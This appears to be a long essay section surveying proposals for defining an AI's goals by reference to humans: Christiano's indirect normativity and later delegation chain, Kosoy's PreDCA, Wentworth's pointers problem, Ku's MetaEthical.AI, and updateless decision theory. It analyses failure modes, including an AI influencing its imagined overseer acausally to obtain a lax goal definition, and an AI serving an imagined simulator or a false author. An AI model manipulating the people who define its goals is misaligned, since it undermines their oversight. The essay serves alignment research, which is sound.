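No real computer could run E(M*), but the AI doesn't need to. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the proposal, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but infeasible to compute exactly. About one number in 8.8 × 10²⁹ near 2^(2^100) is prime, so mathematicians can estimate the total to within a tiny fraction of its size, but nobody knows whether it is odd or even.

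An AI could be in a similar position with U. It might be almost certain that M* would not want everyone killed, but have no idea how M* would weigh houses against birds. That may be enough to act on. Suppose the AI thinks U is equally likely to score a dry plain at 1 and a flooded one at 0, or the reverse. It expects to learn which within a year, and keeping both options open until then lowers the final score by 0.1. Draining or flooding the plain now scores 0.5 on average, and waiting scores 0.9. So developers could give this goal to an AI that starts out on weak hardware. It would protect people and gather resources first, and learn about M* by watching and questioning the real people whom M* resembles.

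A participant in the 2012 discussion worried that the AI might nevertheless decide to run the process and consume the universe to do it. The AI would have to judge how bad that would be by its current estimate of U, and if it used up everything, it would have nothing left to act with. This gives it a reason to stop before then, but it could still use a great deal that people wanted for other purposes.

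### Two models that fit every answer

Suppose the town has asked Ana whether to drain four stretches of marsh. Model A approves any scheme that makes room for more than 50 houses. Model B approves a scheme if the number of houses gained is greater than the number of pairs of nesting birds lost.

| Houses gained | Pairs of birds lost | Ana's answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
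| 120 | 60 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 30 | 70 | No | No | No |
| 10 | 40 | No | No | No |
| 200 | 300 | Nobody asked | Yes | No |

Both models fit the record perfectly, and they disagree about the next question. Ana may know the answer, but the four recorded answers do not contain it. Christiano's definition breaks the tie by taking the shorter program, and which one is shorter can depend on the programming language. Nobody chose that language with Ana's feelings about birds in mind. (Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already taken up the dangers of formal definitions four months before he published the proposal.)

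The town can ask Ana the fifth question and eliminate at least one of the models. Many others will still fit, including some that match her answers about every marsh in the county and differ from her only after she has spent ten years alone at a terminal. More data about ordinary life won't rule those out. The simplicity rule is meant to exclude them, since a model with a special clause for the eleventh year is longer than one without. But real people do change after long isolation, and a short program that fits Ana's ordinary life may not capture how she would change.

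Christiano was less worried about a related objection, that a human mind is so fragile that a slightly wrong simulation would produce nonsense. He thought this fragility made people easier to specify, because a wrong model would soon make wrong predictions that observations would rule out. This is a good answer for models that break down in everyday situations, but it doesn't help with models A and B, which are both sane and would pass any test that didn't include a large scheme with many birds.

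He also argued that a rough description of a mind should be used to define values indirectly, through instructions like "do whatever people want" or "when the time comes, ask them", rather than to read them off directly. Both models of Ana might conclude, after enough thought, that the AI should ask the townspeople, and then the models' disagreement about the marsh would no longer matter. I think this is the best defence of the scheme against underdetermination, because the candidate models need to agree only on who should decide.

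 Even that agreement isn't guaranteed, since Model A might think that only householders should have a say.

The length of the imagined reflection adds to the difficulty. Suppose two models differ on one day in a thousand in a way that affects what they think about next. Over 300 years, or about 110,000 days, the chance that they never diverge is less than one in 10⁴⁷. They could still reach the same conclusions by different routes. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* considers this possibility, comparing the right utility function to a beacon that a traveller who has stopped on a lower hill can still see. Its author finds this too uncertain to stake the future on. If M* settles on the wrong utility function, the author expects Goodhart's law to apply, meaning that a measure that tracks a goal well in ordinary use can stop tracking it when somebody maximizes the measure.

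### Whether the AI could influence the imagined person

The AI tries to get a high number, and M* decides how to define it. M* might reason about how the AI would respond to different definitions, in which case the AI's dispositions would affect M*'s choice even though the AI never sends M* a message. A participant in the 2012 discussion called this acausal control and thought it might be a strong argument against indirect normativity altogether.

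Suppose M* is choosing between a strict definition, which gives the AI credit only for what people would want after careful thought, and a lax one, which gives it full marks for keeping the sea out for ten years. If M* foresees that the AI would do nothing under the strict definition but work hard under the lax one, M* may settle for the lax one, because ten years of protection is better than none. The AI would then get full marks because M* gave in to a threat that M* had inferred without being told of it.

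One reply was that M* should take no input from the AI and should not simulate it while writing the definition. This reverses the usual idea of keeping a dangerous AI in a box, since the people are isolated instead. Christiano answered that people who had become powerful enough would choose to simulate the AI or take input from it, because that is how they would control it. They couldn't reward the AI for behaving well if the definition didn't depend on its behaviour.

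The participants partly resolved this by separating two kinds of influence. The AI should influence the final number but not M*'s choice of definition, just as a pupil's answers should affect her mark but not the marking scheme. Another participant thought even this was only a rule of thumb, because once M* understood enough theory, M* might want to predict the AI's response to several candidate definitions before choosing one.

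The separation blocks the threat in the example, because an M* who never asks what the AI would do can't be frightened by the answer. But M* can simulate anything on a vast computer, so the developers would be relying on M* to be careful. They could choose someone who understands the danger, so the choice of person matters even more.

### Whether the imagined person would be wise enough

One reader who welcomed the proposal pointed out that it would fail if the person chosen were a village fool, and asked how anyone could be sure that a reasonably intelligent person was good enough. M* does not have to settle ethics alone. M* could spend the first century designing better thinkers to take over the work, or could tell the AI to consult living people. M* would still have to recognise the limits of M*'s own judgement and choose successors well, which is easier than solving moral philosophy,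 though plenty of intelligent people would fail at it.

The environment could also damage a wise person. If M* spends two hundred years alone and concludes that solitude is the highest good, most people would say the process had gone wrong. A later critic argued from cases like this that the output can't define human values, because we can already describe, from outside, how the process could fail. In 2012 Christiano claimed only that the goal was "not terrible", which could be true even if it doesn't define what is good. In practice, though, an AI that maximises U still has no reason to check whether M* went astray.

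*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects to putting any one person in this position, and calls M* a "philosopher-sovereign". Developers could instead model many people, or everyone, and look for a consensus. As the post notes, this brings the scheme closer to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which the post's author prefers.

### Specifying a human

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher working on a rival scheme, pointed out that Christiano's scheme requires a formal specification of a human. Developers could build one by hand, which would take a great deal of neuroscience, or the AI could construct one from observations, provided that nobody can mislead it by simulating its situation.

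Developers who build the model by hand have to make moral choices that look technical. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of whether to include hunger in the model. Its author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, but people's sympathy for others seems to depend on their capacity to suffer, including from hunger. The author also thinks best while walking or lying face down on a couch, and other people will have other habits that the model may or may not need.

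Fitting a program to a record avoids some of these choices. The developers don't have to decide whether M* feels hunger, because the shortest program that reproduces Ana's behaviour will include whatever that requires. They still have to decide what to record and whether the imagined room contains any food. If they recorded Ana only after lunch, they will know little about what M* does when it gets no lunch.

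Kosoy's own scheme had no room or terminal. Her AI would look for the utility function U that makes it most reasonable, in a formal sense, to describe a given human as an intelligent agent pursuing U. It would learn to do this on simulated agents whose utility functions are known, and then do it for people. She agreed that her scheme needed a specification of a human just as much as Christiano's did.

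Christiano doubted that the practice would transfer, because the AI would have to be unable to tell the simulated agents from people, and an AI can often recognise an ability that it lacks. For example, it can see that people solve Sudoku puzzles even if it can't solve one in a human way. Developers able to simulate such agents would also already have powerful AI, and would have needed a solution sooner. Kosoy replied that the practice agents need only be as complex as the AI's picture of people. The Sudoku example counts against this, because that picture can include the fact that people solve puzzles without including how.

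The two schemes also differ in how much moral theory they build in. Kosoy's has to define in advance what it means for a human to have a utility function, while Christiano's lets M* work that out. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* liked Christiano's 2012 design for this reason, and found it more agnostic about the nature of morality than a later proposal, MetaEthical.AI. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* observes that the design still starts from consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their results, since M* has to express every conclusion as something for an AI to maximise.

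### Whether the AI could understand its own goal

U is defined mathematically by a long record, a search for the shortest program that fits it, and an imagined room. An AI can learn about U from the people around it only if it realises that the record came from one of them. Otherwise, it will treat U as an enormous calculation that talking to Ana can't help with.

The hope in 2012 was that an AI as intelligent as people could reason about what M* would output, since people can, and that it would only have to understand the definition roughly. The same commenter also had doubts. To connect the record with the world, the AI seems to need an assumption such as that its environment is drawn from a universal distribution, which gives some probability to every environment a computer program could produce, and more to those with shorter programs. It isn't clear that an AI with such a complicated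 goal would make that assumption. If it did, it might conclude that it was living in a simulation whose makers could have perverse motives, and act quite differently. The commenter expected a properly formulated updateless decision theory to avoid both problems, and thought that if it didn't, researchers would have to face them anyway.

Someone suggested that the AI could ask M* which distribution to use. The reply was that nobody knew what the distribution should range over, or whether probabilities were the right tool. The AI would need to start with principles good enough to let M* correct them later.

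Kosoy had a more general doubt, arguing that people are good at estimating only certain kinds of mathematical statement, roughly those with short proofs or refutations, and that an agent can't usefully pursue a goal far outside that range. Christiano answered that a person could try her best to maximise the output of some elaborate process of reflection. He thought it would be enough for her to be really good at more immediate tasks, such as gathering resources.

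But he agreed that no known technique could produce an AI with such a goal. Developers train an AI by scoring its attempts, and nobody can calculate U to score them. He thought such approaches should be a fallback at best, in case nothing with more direct feedback worked. Today's language models can discuss the 2012 definition fluently, which removes some of the doubt about whether an AI could understand it, but developers still have no way to score an AI on U.

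### A chain of people in possible tomorrows

Christiano returned to the problem in a 2021 report, written with colleagues, on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report truthfully what it knows. The report contains a new definition of utility. A person today does not have to judge the distant future. She delegates to someone in a possible near future in which her AI has kept people safe, that person delegates to someone a little later, and so on:

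H₀ → H₁ → H₂ → … → H_limit

The AI predicts whom each person would choose and uses the judgement of the last one.

When a reader asked what was wrong with the 2012 version, Christiano gave two reasons for the change. The first, which the same reader had pointed out in 2012, was that an AI capable of acquiring power might still be unable to reason about so abstract a definition. The second, which he considered more minor, was that the old scheme depended on hypothetical humans "very unlike those existing in the real world", who might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours.

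The new definition relies on questions that he expected the AI to find easier. Some are simple predictions about people, and others are predictions about the future that any AI would need to make to gain power. The AI does not have to work out facts about mathematical objects far too complex for people to analyse, like E(M*). The people in the chain live in the real world and their AI protects them, although they may choose to hand some decisions to a digital process that models hypothetical people. Ideally, nobody in the chain could tell that they were in it. Someone who realised "I must be one of the people who define the utility function" would also realise that her world was probably one the AI had only imagined.

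The reader doubted that the new people were any more real than the old ones. The AI can bring about only one future, so most of the possible next days in which people might receive this authority will never happen. Suppose each person in the chain picks a possible next day that has a 90 percent chance of happening. After a thousand days, the chance that the last person's world comes about is less than one in 10⁴⁵. The reader argued that an AI seeking power needs to predict likely futures and might be bad at predicting people in such an unlikely one.

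Christiano answered that he meant people very similar to, and ideally indistinguishable from, those who will actually exist. He was wary of "very alien" humans because they would be hard to predict and might behave strangely. An exact history can be very improbable even when the people in it are ordinary, just as any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is. The reader's worry is therefore serious only if the chain drifts towards unfamiliar worlds. Even if it doesn't, H_limit is usually a hypothetical person, though one in much more ordinary conditions than M*.

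The reader also asked how the AI could get H_limit's opinion about today, when she would be busy with her own life. The AI could imagine copying her into a virtual room and explaining the situation, but the copy would know that she wasn't in the real world, which Christiano wanted to avoid. He proposed asking each person only what she wants for her own future.

Suppose in one future the AI has gathered stone while there was time, and in another it has not. People in both ask for a sea wall. In the first future the AI can build a good wall, which scores 1, but in the second it can build only a poor one, which scores 0.2. The AI therefore gathers the stone. The people never have to compare the two futures, and those in the second don't know that their disappointment will lead the AI to choose the first.

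Christiano did not think this would work in its strong form. People in the second future might grow wiser and realise that the AI had made a mistake years ago. If they say so, the AI will choose a different future and they will never exist, so they might prefer to claim to be satisfied and ask only for things their AI can already provide. Both futures would then score 1, and the AI would have no reason to gather stone. The developers could try to restore that reason by having people compare futures more directly, but he didn't see how to do this without giving up the separation between the people who judge and the people the AI can influence. That separation was what kept the AI from gaining by manipulation.

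He admitted that he did not know how to deal with this, and thought that many other ways of defining values had worse versions of the same problem. Some seemed to avoid it only because they were vague about what "values" meant.

The new scheme does make part of the definition easier to test. If the AI predicts what Ana will want in a situation that could arise tomorrow, and the situation arises, someone can ask her what she wants. For situations that never arise, the AI still has to rely on a model that fits the record.

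## Pointing to the people who actually made the data

Developers who don't want an AI to follow a model of Ana can tell it to follow whoever actually wrote the data. A person understands this instruction immediately, but it is hard to build into a machine, because an AI can know exactly who wrote its data without having any goal that concerns them.

### Knowing the authors without serving them

In *a case for ai alignment being difficult*, Jessica Taylor illustrates the difficulty with an example in which Alice wants plenty of good food in her own stomach. If Bob copied that goal, he would fill his own stomach. To satisfy Alice, he has to translate it into a goal about her and bring her food. Taylor thinks that an AI would need a general way to make such translations, and that nobody has worked one out. She compares it to the theory of relativity, which converts positions and speeds from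 one observer's frame of reference to another's. Alice's taste in art would be harder to translate than her desire for food, because it depends on more of the details of her mind.

A critic asked Taylor why this should be difficult when the AI's model of the world already contains the information. She answered that the difficulty is in specifying a goal that uses this information. Developers can see whether a robot has washed the dishes without breaking them, but they can't check its estimate of what Alice wants in the same way, because a want is a state of mind. The critic proposed collecting a large set of human judgements and training the AI to predict them. Taylor replied that this would capture what people say about their values, and that people would have reason not to give control of the future to an AI that aims for their approval.

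Developers can check who wrote a text more easily than what the writer wants, because they often have independent evidence of authorship. They can therefore reward an AI for naming the right person, but this only teaches it to answer a question about the writer, not to follow her preferences.

The discussion of *a case for ai alignment being difficult* includes the suggestion that developers first build tool-like AI assistants that are good at philosophy, then use them to work on the problem. Someone would still have to judge whether the assistants had solved it.

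### Ghosts, trees and authors

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts, which don't exist. This person wants ghosts to be happy, and wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing that they are. Wentworth argues that people's values concern things in their own picture of the world, most of which they infer and don't observe directly. For example, someone sees patches of colour and infers trees, neighbours and perhaps ghosts.

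The AI's picture of the world differs from Ana's. If it plans with hers, it will make her mistakes, but its own may contain nothing that corresponds to what she cares about. Trees are a fairly easy case, because any intelligent observer would notice that studying one tree helps to predict others. Wentworth thinks the hard part is to say in general which things in the world, if any, correspond to the things in somebody's head.

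It is usually clear who wrote a text. Ana wrote her letter, and any competent investigator would conclude that she did. But a corpus may also contain an encyclopedia article that hundreds of people edited, posts from an account that three friends share, and text that another language model produced. For these, "whoever wrote this" has no single obvious referent, so the developers have to decide what they mean by it before the AI can look for anyone.

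Identifying the right author also doesn't tell the AI much about what she values. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide in an obscure country, but hardly any of the pictures show the genocide, so the person ranks that world as high as one without a genocide. The AI may conclude that people mind genocides only when they appear in the news.

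Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead wouldn't fix this, because they can't foresee all the results and may lack the concepts they need, as a premodern thinker would if asked about genetic engineering. A person's behaviour also doesn't reveal how much she values the happiness of strangers her actions will never affect.

### Two possible authors of the same letters

Suppose the corpus consists of letters to a town newspaper, all signed by Ana, who did write them. A rival hypothesis is that Ben, the editor, made them up. Both hypotheses predict every word of the letters equally well, but the false one is 10 bits shorter. A simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit, so

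P(Ben | letters) / P(Ana | letters) = 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

If there are no other candidates, the AI gives Ana a probability of 1/1,025, or about 0.1 percent. Ana wants the coastal plain dry, and Ben wants it flooded.

The developers could define the author as "the writer in the shortest hypothesis that fits the letters", which refers to Ben. An AI that follows him under this definition isn't making a mistake, and learning more about Ana won't change what it does. If somebody found her drafts, the AI could agree that she wrote the letters and still flood the plain, because the shortest hypothesis that fits the letters would be the same. Christiano's human model works like this, since it defines the person as the shortest program that fits the record.

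If the developers define the author as "whoever wrote the letters", that means Ana. The AI is still 99.9 percent sure that Ben wrote them, so at first it also aims to flood the plain. But now it is wrong by its own standard, and evidence can correct it. Suppose it makes independent discoveries, each twice as likely if Ana wrote the letters as if Ben did. Ten of them bring the odds to about even, and twenty make them about 1,000 to 1 in her favour.

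However, the AI may not investigate. Suppose it scores 1 if the true author gets what she wants and 0 otherwise. Flooding the plain immediately has an expected score of 1,024/1,025. A perfect investigation would raise that to 1, so the AI will not investigate if the penalty for doing so is more than 1/1,025. Developers who refer to the true author therefore still have to worry about the prior, or else make the penalty almost zero.

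No investigation would help if the false hypothesis and the truth predicted everything the AI will ever observe equally well. The AI would then serve Ben forever, even though its goal would refer to Ana.

### People who could have prevented the AI from existing

Vanessa Kosoy, whose earlier scheme was a rival to Christiano's, later proposed PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a way for an AI to find the people behind it. It builds on Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which sets out a theory of how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. The AI's hypotheses cover both the state of the physical world and the outputs of computer programs. To find out whether the universe is running a certain program, the AI checks whether the world would look different if that program had a different output.

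Tamsin Leake's overview, *PreDCA*, illustrates this with a program that tests whether 2^82,589,933 − 1 is prime and outputs "true". If the world would look different had the output been "false", then something in the world is running the program. The theory treats human minds as programs too, so the AI can use the same test to look for people.

The AI first identifies its precursors, the agents who could have followed some policy under which its code would never have run. The developer who could have deleted the code is a precursor, and so is her grandmother, who could have stayed childless. Since this might include every human who ever lived, Kosoy adds a test of causal closeness. The AI supposes that one agent acts at random and measures how much those actions would reveal about what another agent observes later. Roughly, the user is the precursor with the quickest two-way connection to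 the AI, such as someone at the keyboard rather than someone in the next room.

The test gives no usable answer when a hypothesis implies that the developer was certain to build the AI, because supposing that she didn't build it contradicts the hypothesis. Kosoy suggests also applying the test to vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave open whether she built it.

Next, the AI classifies each precursor as benign, irrelevant or malign. Humans count as benign, and animals and earlier AIs in the AI's real history count as irrelevant. A precursor that is clearly none of these, such as an alien running a simulation, counts as malign, and the AI discards any hypothesis that contains one. The AI can base the classification on a precursor's intelligence and computing resources, perhaps together with a rough model of the human brain.

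The AI then infers what the human precursors want. Oesterheld (2016) explains why this needs a theory. Textbook models draw a line between agent and environment, but the physical world comes without such lines, so somebody has to say which objects are agents and what their utility functions are. Kosoy's answer, in Leake's presentation, is that Ana probably has utility function U if U is simple and few policies would serve it as well as hers does:

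Pr(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr_π[U(π) ≥ U(Ana's policy)]

K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U, and π is a policy drawn at random.

Suppose a basket holds 16 kinds of fruit and vegetables, half of them red. Ana takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato, and someone refills the basket after each choice. "Take red things" might need 5 bits, and a random chooser would do as well as Ana with probability 1/16, so its weight is 2⁻⁵ × 16 = 1/2. "Take exactly those four in that order" might need 20 bits, and a random chooser would match it with probability 1/65,536, so its weight is 2⁻²⁰ × 65,536 = 1/16. The AI therefore gives the red explanation eight times as much weight.

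A similar comparison between performance and complexity determines whether something is an agent at all. A table scores perfectly on a utility function that rewards being exactly that table, but the function would have to describe the table in full, which would make it far too long for the table to count as an agent.

Finally, the AI combines the utility functions of the human precursors and acts on the result. If it is still unsure which hypothesis is true, it can put the utility functions from the different hypotheses on a common scale, or hold a vote among the hypotheses with weights that depend on their prior probabilities. Like U_fix, the AI follows people's earlier values, here the ones they had before the AI started.

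PreDCA uses a counterfactual test to find actual people. The AI imagines a world in which the developer deleted the code, but only to establish that the real developer could have done so. It then follows the real developer's preferences, not those of anyone in the imagined world.

But the people it finds may not be the authors. If "the AI's code" means the exact program that came out of training, then leaving out a single comment would have changed some of the numbers in it, and strictly speaking that program would never have run. That makes every author a precursor, but also the electricians who wired the data centre. If "the AI's code" means the program before it had seen any data, most authors are not precursors, because they could not have prevented it by writing something else. The closeness test makes this worse because it favours whoever is at the keyboard.

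Developers who wanted to pick out the authors would have to ask a narrower question, such as which people would have changed the words in the corpus by choosing differently. Ana fits that description, but so do the sub-editor who cut her letter and the teacher who taught her to write. The developers would therefore still need a test of closeness, this time to the text.

Kosoy has named several weaknesses herself. The definition of a precursor may have gaps, and she had no concrete plan for building the classifier. Also, if an AI became confident about whom it served, it would defer to those people only as far as the utility function it had inferred for them required.

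### Which programs is the universe running?

The most detailed published criticism is Soto's *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* (2022). He argues that the test for whether the universe is running a program instead detects whether the universe contains information about the program's output. Suppose one program looks for a contradiction in a mathematical theory, another looks for a proof that there is none, and one of them must succeed. If the universe is running only the first, then imagining a different output for the second means imagining a different output for the first too. The world would look different, so the AI concludes that the universe is running both.

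In the discussion that followed, Soto described a simulated human who gets an electric shock if and only if a computer finds a contradiction in the theory. Hearing whether the human screams gives the same information as a plain search for contradictions. Soto wondered whether an AI that knew of the plain search would conclude that there was a human too.

Kosoy answered that a human in a room produces many outputs besides the scream, and that the universe has no information about those other outputs if only the search is running. This answer seems to work for human minds, which do so much that a simpler program is unlikely to carry all the same information. The test may still go wrong for small programs, but that matters less to an AI looking for its creators.

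Soto also points out, and Kosoy acknowledges, that the theory as it stood let an AI value only the running of computations, never their absence. If Ana wants nobody to be in pain, the AI could find her and still be unable to represent what she wants. Soto thought fixing this would take a theoretical breakthrough, because a patch would spoil the simplicity that made the framework attractive.

### When the AI may be in a simulation

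The hardest rival hypotheses to rule out are those in which somebody is simulating everything the AI sees. Some of them may be shorter to describe than our world, with its long and complicated history. If the AI finds such a hypothesis probable enough, it will treat the imagined simulator as its creator and serve the simulator's wishes, even if nobody is running a simulation.

PreDCA originally dealt with this by classifying simulators as malign. Soto mainly worries that the AI has to consider an enormous number of hypotheses, and that the developers would rely on approximate methods to remove the bad ones. Imagined simulators can also resemble humans closely enough to get past the classifier. Suppose simulation hypotheses together outweigh the truth by 1,024 to 1, and the classifier removes 99 percent of their weight. They still outweigh the truth by 10.24 to 1, so the AI is 91 percent confident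 in a false creator. If the classifier removes 99.99 percent, the AI is still about 9 percent confident in a false creator.

Kosoy replied that she no longer thought the AI needed a model of human thinking to tell humans from simulators. She had come to rely instead on the conjecture that an AI and its user will reach similar beliefs if they live in the same universe, can each see what the other sees, and start from similar assumptions. A simulation good enough to fool the AI indefinitely would have to include a detailed copy of the user, who should then find the simulation hypothesis just as plausible as the AI does. The user in that hypothesis would still be the user, and the AI would still be working for her. As a safeguard, the AI would count every agent within a certain causal distance of it as a possible user, and discard any hypothesis that didn't contain exactly one.

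Soto asked whether a simulator could slow the signals between the AI and the user, so that the user fell outside this limit. Kosoy answered that the simulation has to match what the AI would see in the real world, or its observations will refute it. The simulator therefore has to compute how the user and the AI respond to each other. Soto thought tiny delays might still go unnoticed, and Kosoy replied that a tiny delay would leave the user inside the limit. She was more concerned about a simulation with such a crude copy of the user that it wouldn't count as an agent. To cover that case, the theory might need a definition of a roughly simulated person.

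Kosoy compared her aim to cryptography, where some protocols resist every possible attack as long as certain assumptions hold. This answers the argument that a defence must fail because there are so many possible attacks. But she had yet to prove her conjecture, and she noted that it might hold only if the AI and the user already had similar utility functions. In that case, the theorem could assume what it was supposed to establish.

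Even a proof wouldn't rule out Ben, because he is human and lives in the same town as Ana, so the AI has no reason to classify him as malign. In a case like theirs, the AI needs ordinary evidence about who wrote the letters.

### Reading values from actual brains

PreDCA infers what people want from how well their behaviour serves various goals, whereas June Ku's MetaEthical.AI starts from their brains. Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including adult human brains, and uses these to define a goal for the AI. Ku has written the definition as code and invited critics to name any function in it that nobody knows how to compute.

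The AI first treats Ana's brain as running a decision algorithm made up of beliefs and preferences. It looks for the algorithm that matches the structure of the causal processes in her brain, summarises her behaviour most compactly, and makes her as reasonable as the facts allow. It then works out what her thoughts are about. Her simplest thoughts refer to her own sensations. More complicated ones use logic and causation, as in "the cause of this sound and that smell", which lets her think about the marsh outside her window. To find out what she ought to value, the AI considers how her thinking might develop and gives more weight to developments that satisfy the standards she uses to judge her own decisions.

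Ku compared this with Christiano's 2012 proposal, which simulates the whole person, including her biases and moral blind spots. Ku also shared the worry that the strange surroundings of the simulation might damage the simulated person. Ku prefers to extend only the person's reasoning. If Ana wants never to reconsider an opinion because her friends would think less of her for doing so, the AI ignores that wish unless the standards she appeals to when she reflects support it.

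This makes Ku's scheme more dependent on its theory of good reasoning. If the theory misclassified one of Ana's deepest commitments as a bias, the AI would discard that commitment, whereas a simulated Ana could notice and protest. Ku hoped to reduce this risk by checking the theory against people's concept of what one ought to do, by having the AI show its work, and ideally by letting the theory revise itself. A simulated Ana might also make the same mistake, or might no longer be sane enough to protest.

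Another critic doubted that what a brain wants depends only on the brain. A thermostat's metal strip opens and closes a switch, but nobody can say what temperature the thermostat is "trying" to reach without knowing whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Similarly, an AI might decide that people value pleasant brain states if the first human it met had a brain wired to produce constant pleasure, or that they value nutritious food if it first met hunter-gatherers.

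Ku replied that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states, and that people can refer to the outside world because they reason about what causes their sensations. The AI should attribute thoughts about the outside world to Ana if doing so better explains her brain and behaviour. The critic asked who the explanation had to be better for, since a being that could predict every particle in her brain would not need to talk about wants. He would want to tell such a being to model him by his own standards of what counts as wanting something. Ku's definition does include a standard, which favours compact and charitable explanations, but the developers have to choose that standard because the brain doesn't supply it.

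MetaEthical.AI also doesn't find the authors. Its code takes a set of brains as input, so somebody has to decide whose brains to include. If the authors are dead, the AI would have to reconstruct their brains from whatever traces are left. PreDCA also reads people's values from the past, and a reader worried that someone could destroy records or plant false ones. The answer was that a capable AI would notice other traces of what really happened. That may be true of last year's events, but if a woman who died 150 years ago left only three letters, the AI will probably find many possible people who could have written them and have no way to tell which one she was.

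### Values that contain "me" and "my family"

An AI could find the right people and learn their values correctly but still misapply those values, because people often express them with words like "me" and "us". Phil Goetz raises this problem in *On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto* and develops it in a longer essay.

Suppose Ana writes, "I would do anything for my family," and an AI adopts this value. The AI could care about the particular people in Ana's family, which philosophers call a *de re* reading. It could instead look for a rule that explains why she cares about them, such as kindness to whoever depends on you, and care about anyone who fits the rule. This is a *de dicto* reading. Or it could keep the word "my" and care about its own family, whatever that would be for an AI, which is a *de se* reading.

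Goetz applies this to the fact that humans mostly care about humans. He thinks the *de re* reading is implausible, because it would be an unlikely coincidence if people had looked through all the species on Earth and happened to choose their own. Under the *de dicto* reading, an AI might discover that AIs fit the rule better than humans do. The *de se* reading fits evolution best, and an AI that adopted it would care about AIs. He concludes that even a perfect copy of human values could lead to disaster.

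He may well be right about why humans favour humans. But an AI that serves people doesn't have to adopt their values as its own. It can infer what each person wants and then try to satisfy that person. If U_h(w) says how good the future w is for person h, the AI can maximise

U_AI(w) = Σ_h U_h(w).

The words "my family" in U_Ana refer to Ana's family, no matter who calculates it. Taylor's example of Bob bringing food to Alice works the same way, although Taylor wasn't responding to Goetz. An AI that read the words as referring to itself would expect Ana to spend her wages on its servers. She wouldn't, so ordinary inference from her behaviour would also expose the mistake.

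Goetz also objects that if developers replace every "us" with "humans", the AI's values lose the reasons that supported them, and it may hold them as inflexibly as a fanatic. That would be a problem for an AI with human values of its own, but an AI that serves Ana can keep her reasons in its model of her and revise its estimate of what she wants when those reasons no longer apply.

The worry applies more strongly to systems that learn by imitation. A language model learns to continue sentences in which people write "I" and "my family", and developers then use it as a speaker in its own right. If it acted on such sentences, "I" could refer to the model.

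### Can a language model refer to its authors?

Developers might tell a language model in plain words to follow "the people who wrote your training data", but philosophers disagree about whether such a model's words refer to anyone.

Kripke, who introduced rigid designators, also argued that a name refers to its bearer through a chain of speakers, each of whom uses it for whomever the previous speaker meant. Someone whose only belief about Einstein is the false one that he invented the atomic bomb still refers to Einstein. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* reports Steffen Koch's view that language models join these chains when they learn from people's posts, because they "pick up and henceforth apply words in just the same way" as people use them in the posts.

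The article's author disagrees. He argues that the posts provide only data about which words tend to follow which. Similarly, if someone counted how often the word "and" appears in philosophy books, what Kant meant would make no difference to the count. But he thinks a model's words can refer in another way, through the intentions of the people who designed it. When his thermostat displays 70.3°F, the reading is true or false because somebody designed the thermostat to show the temperature. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account. When their bank's computer writes to "Samuel", the name refers to one of them, though nobody at the bank is thinking of either. He thinks that if a copy of ChatGPT had come into existence by accident, without learning from anything people wrote, its sentences would not be true.

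His case against Koch is weaker than his case for design. He relies partly on ChatGPT's own description of how it works, which he treats as a summary of published facts. The comparison with counting "and" also leaves out how closely a model's use of "Einstein" depends on how people have used the name. He says that training gives the program an implicit theory of meaning, and he accepts that people pass names along without explicitly intending to. Whether training counts as a link in the chain may therefore depend on how much intention a link requires.

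A chain alone can't determine what "the people who wrote my training data" refers to, because "my" is an indexical. In Ana's letters, "my" refers to Ana. If a model inherited this referent, the phrase would refer to the people who wrote *Ana's* training data, and there are none. The model has to inherit the rule for "my" and apply it to itself. If reference comes from design, the phrase refers to the actual authors when the developers intended that and the system works as they intended. Developers who were thinking only of their paid raters may have given the phrase a narrower reference than its words suggest.

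## Deciding whether creators in other possible worlds count

An updateless AI keeps giving weight to possible worlds after its evidence has ruled them out. It can therefore act partly for people who never existed, even if it knows exactly who wrote its data and has a goal that refers to those people. Its actual creators (the authors and developers taken together) would then share its help with the creators it would have had in other possible worlds.

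### Why anyone would want an updateless AI

The usual argument for updateless choice comes from a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. Omega, an imaginary being who always predicts correctly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks you for $100. On heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the money.

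Paying now gets you nothing, so it seems you should refuse. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing had an expected value of zero, so you would have signed a contract that forced you to pay.

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, described an AI that pays without a contract. He models possible worlds as programs that call on the AI's decision procedure, and the AI gives whatever output makes the whole set of programs run best by its preferences. When it learns that the coin has landed on the losing side, it doesn't set the other program's probability to zero, so the $10,000 still counts. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as

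EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) U(E)

where f is a complete plan that assigns an output to every possible input, E is a possible history, M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the AI follows f, and U(E) is its value. The AI finds the best plan before it looks at any input. After that, it only has to look up what the plan prescribes.

An updateless AI still responds to evidence, because its plan can prescribe different outputs for different inputs. In another of Dai's examples, someone draws balls from an urn of five red and five white ones, without putting them back, and the AI earns points for accurate predictions. The best plan gives red a probability of 5/10 at first and 4/9 after one red ball, as ordinary learning would. An updateless AI behaves differently from an ordinary one only when what it does after one observation affects how well things go after a different one, as in the mugging.

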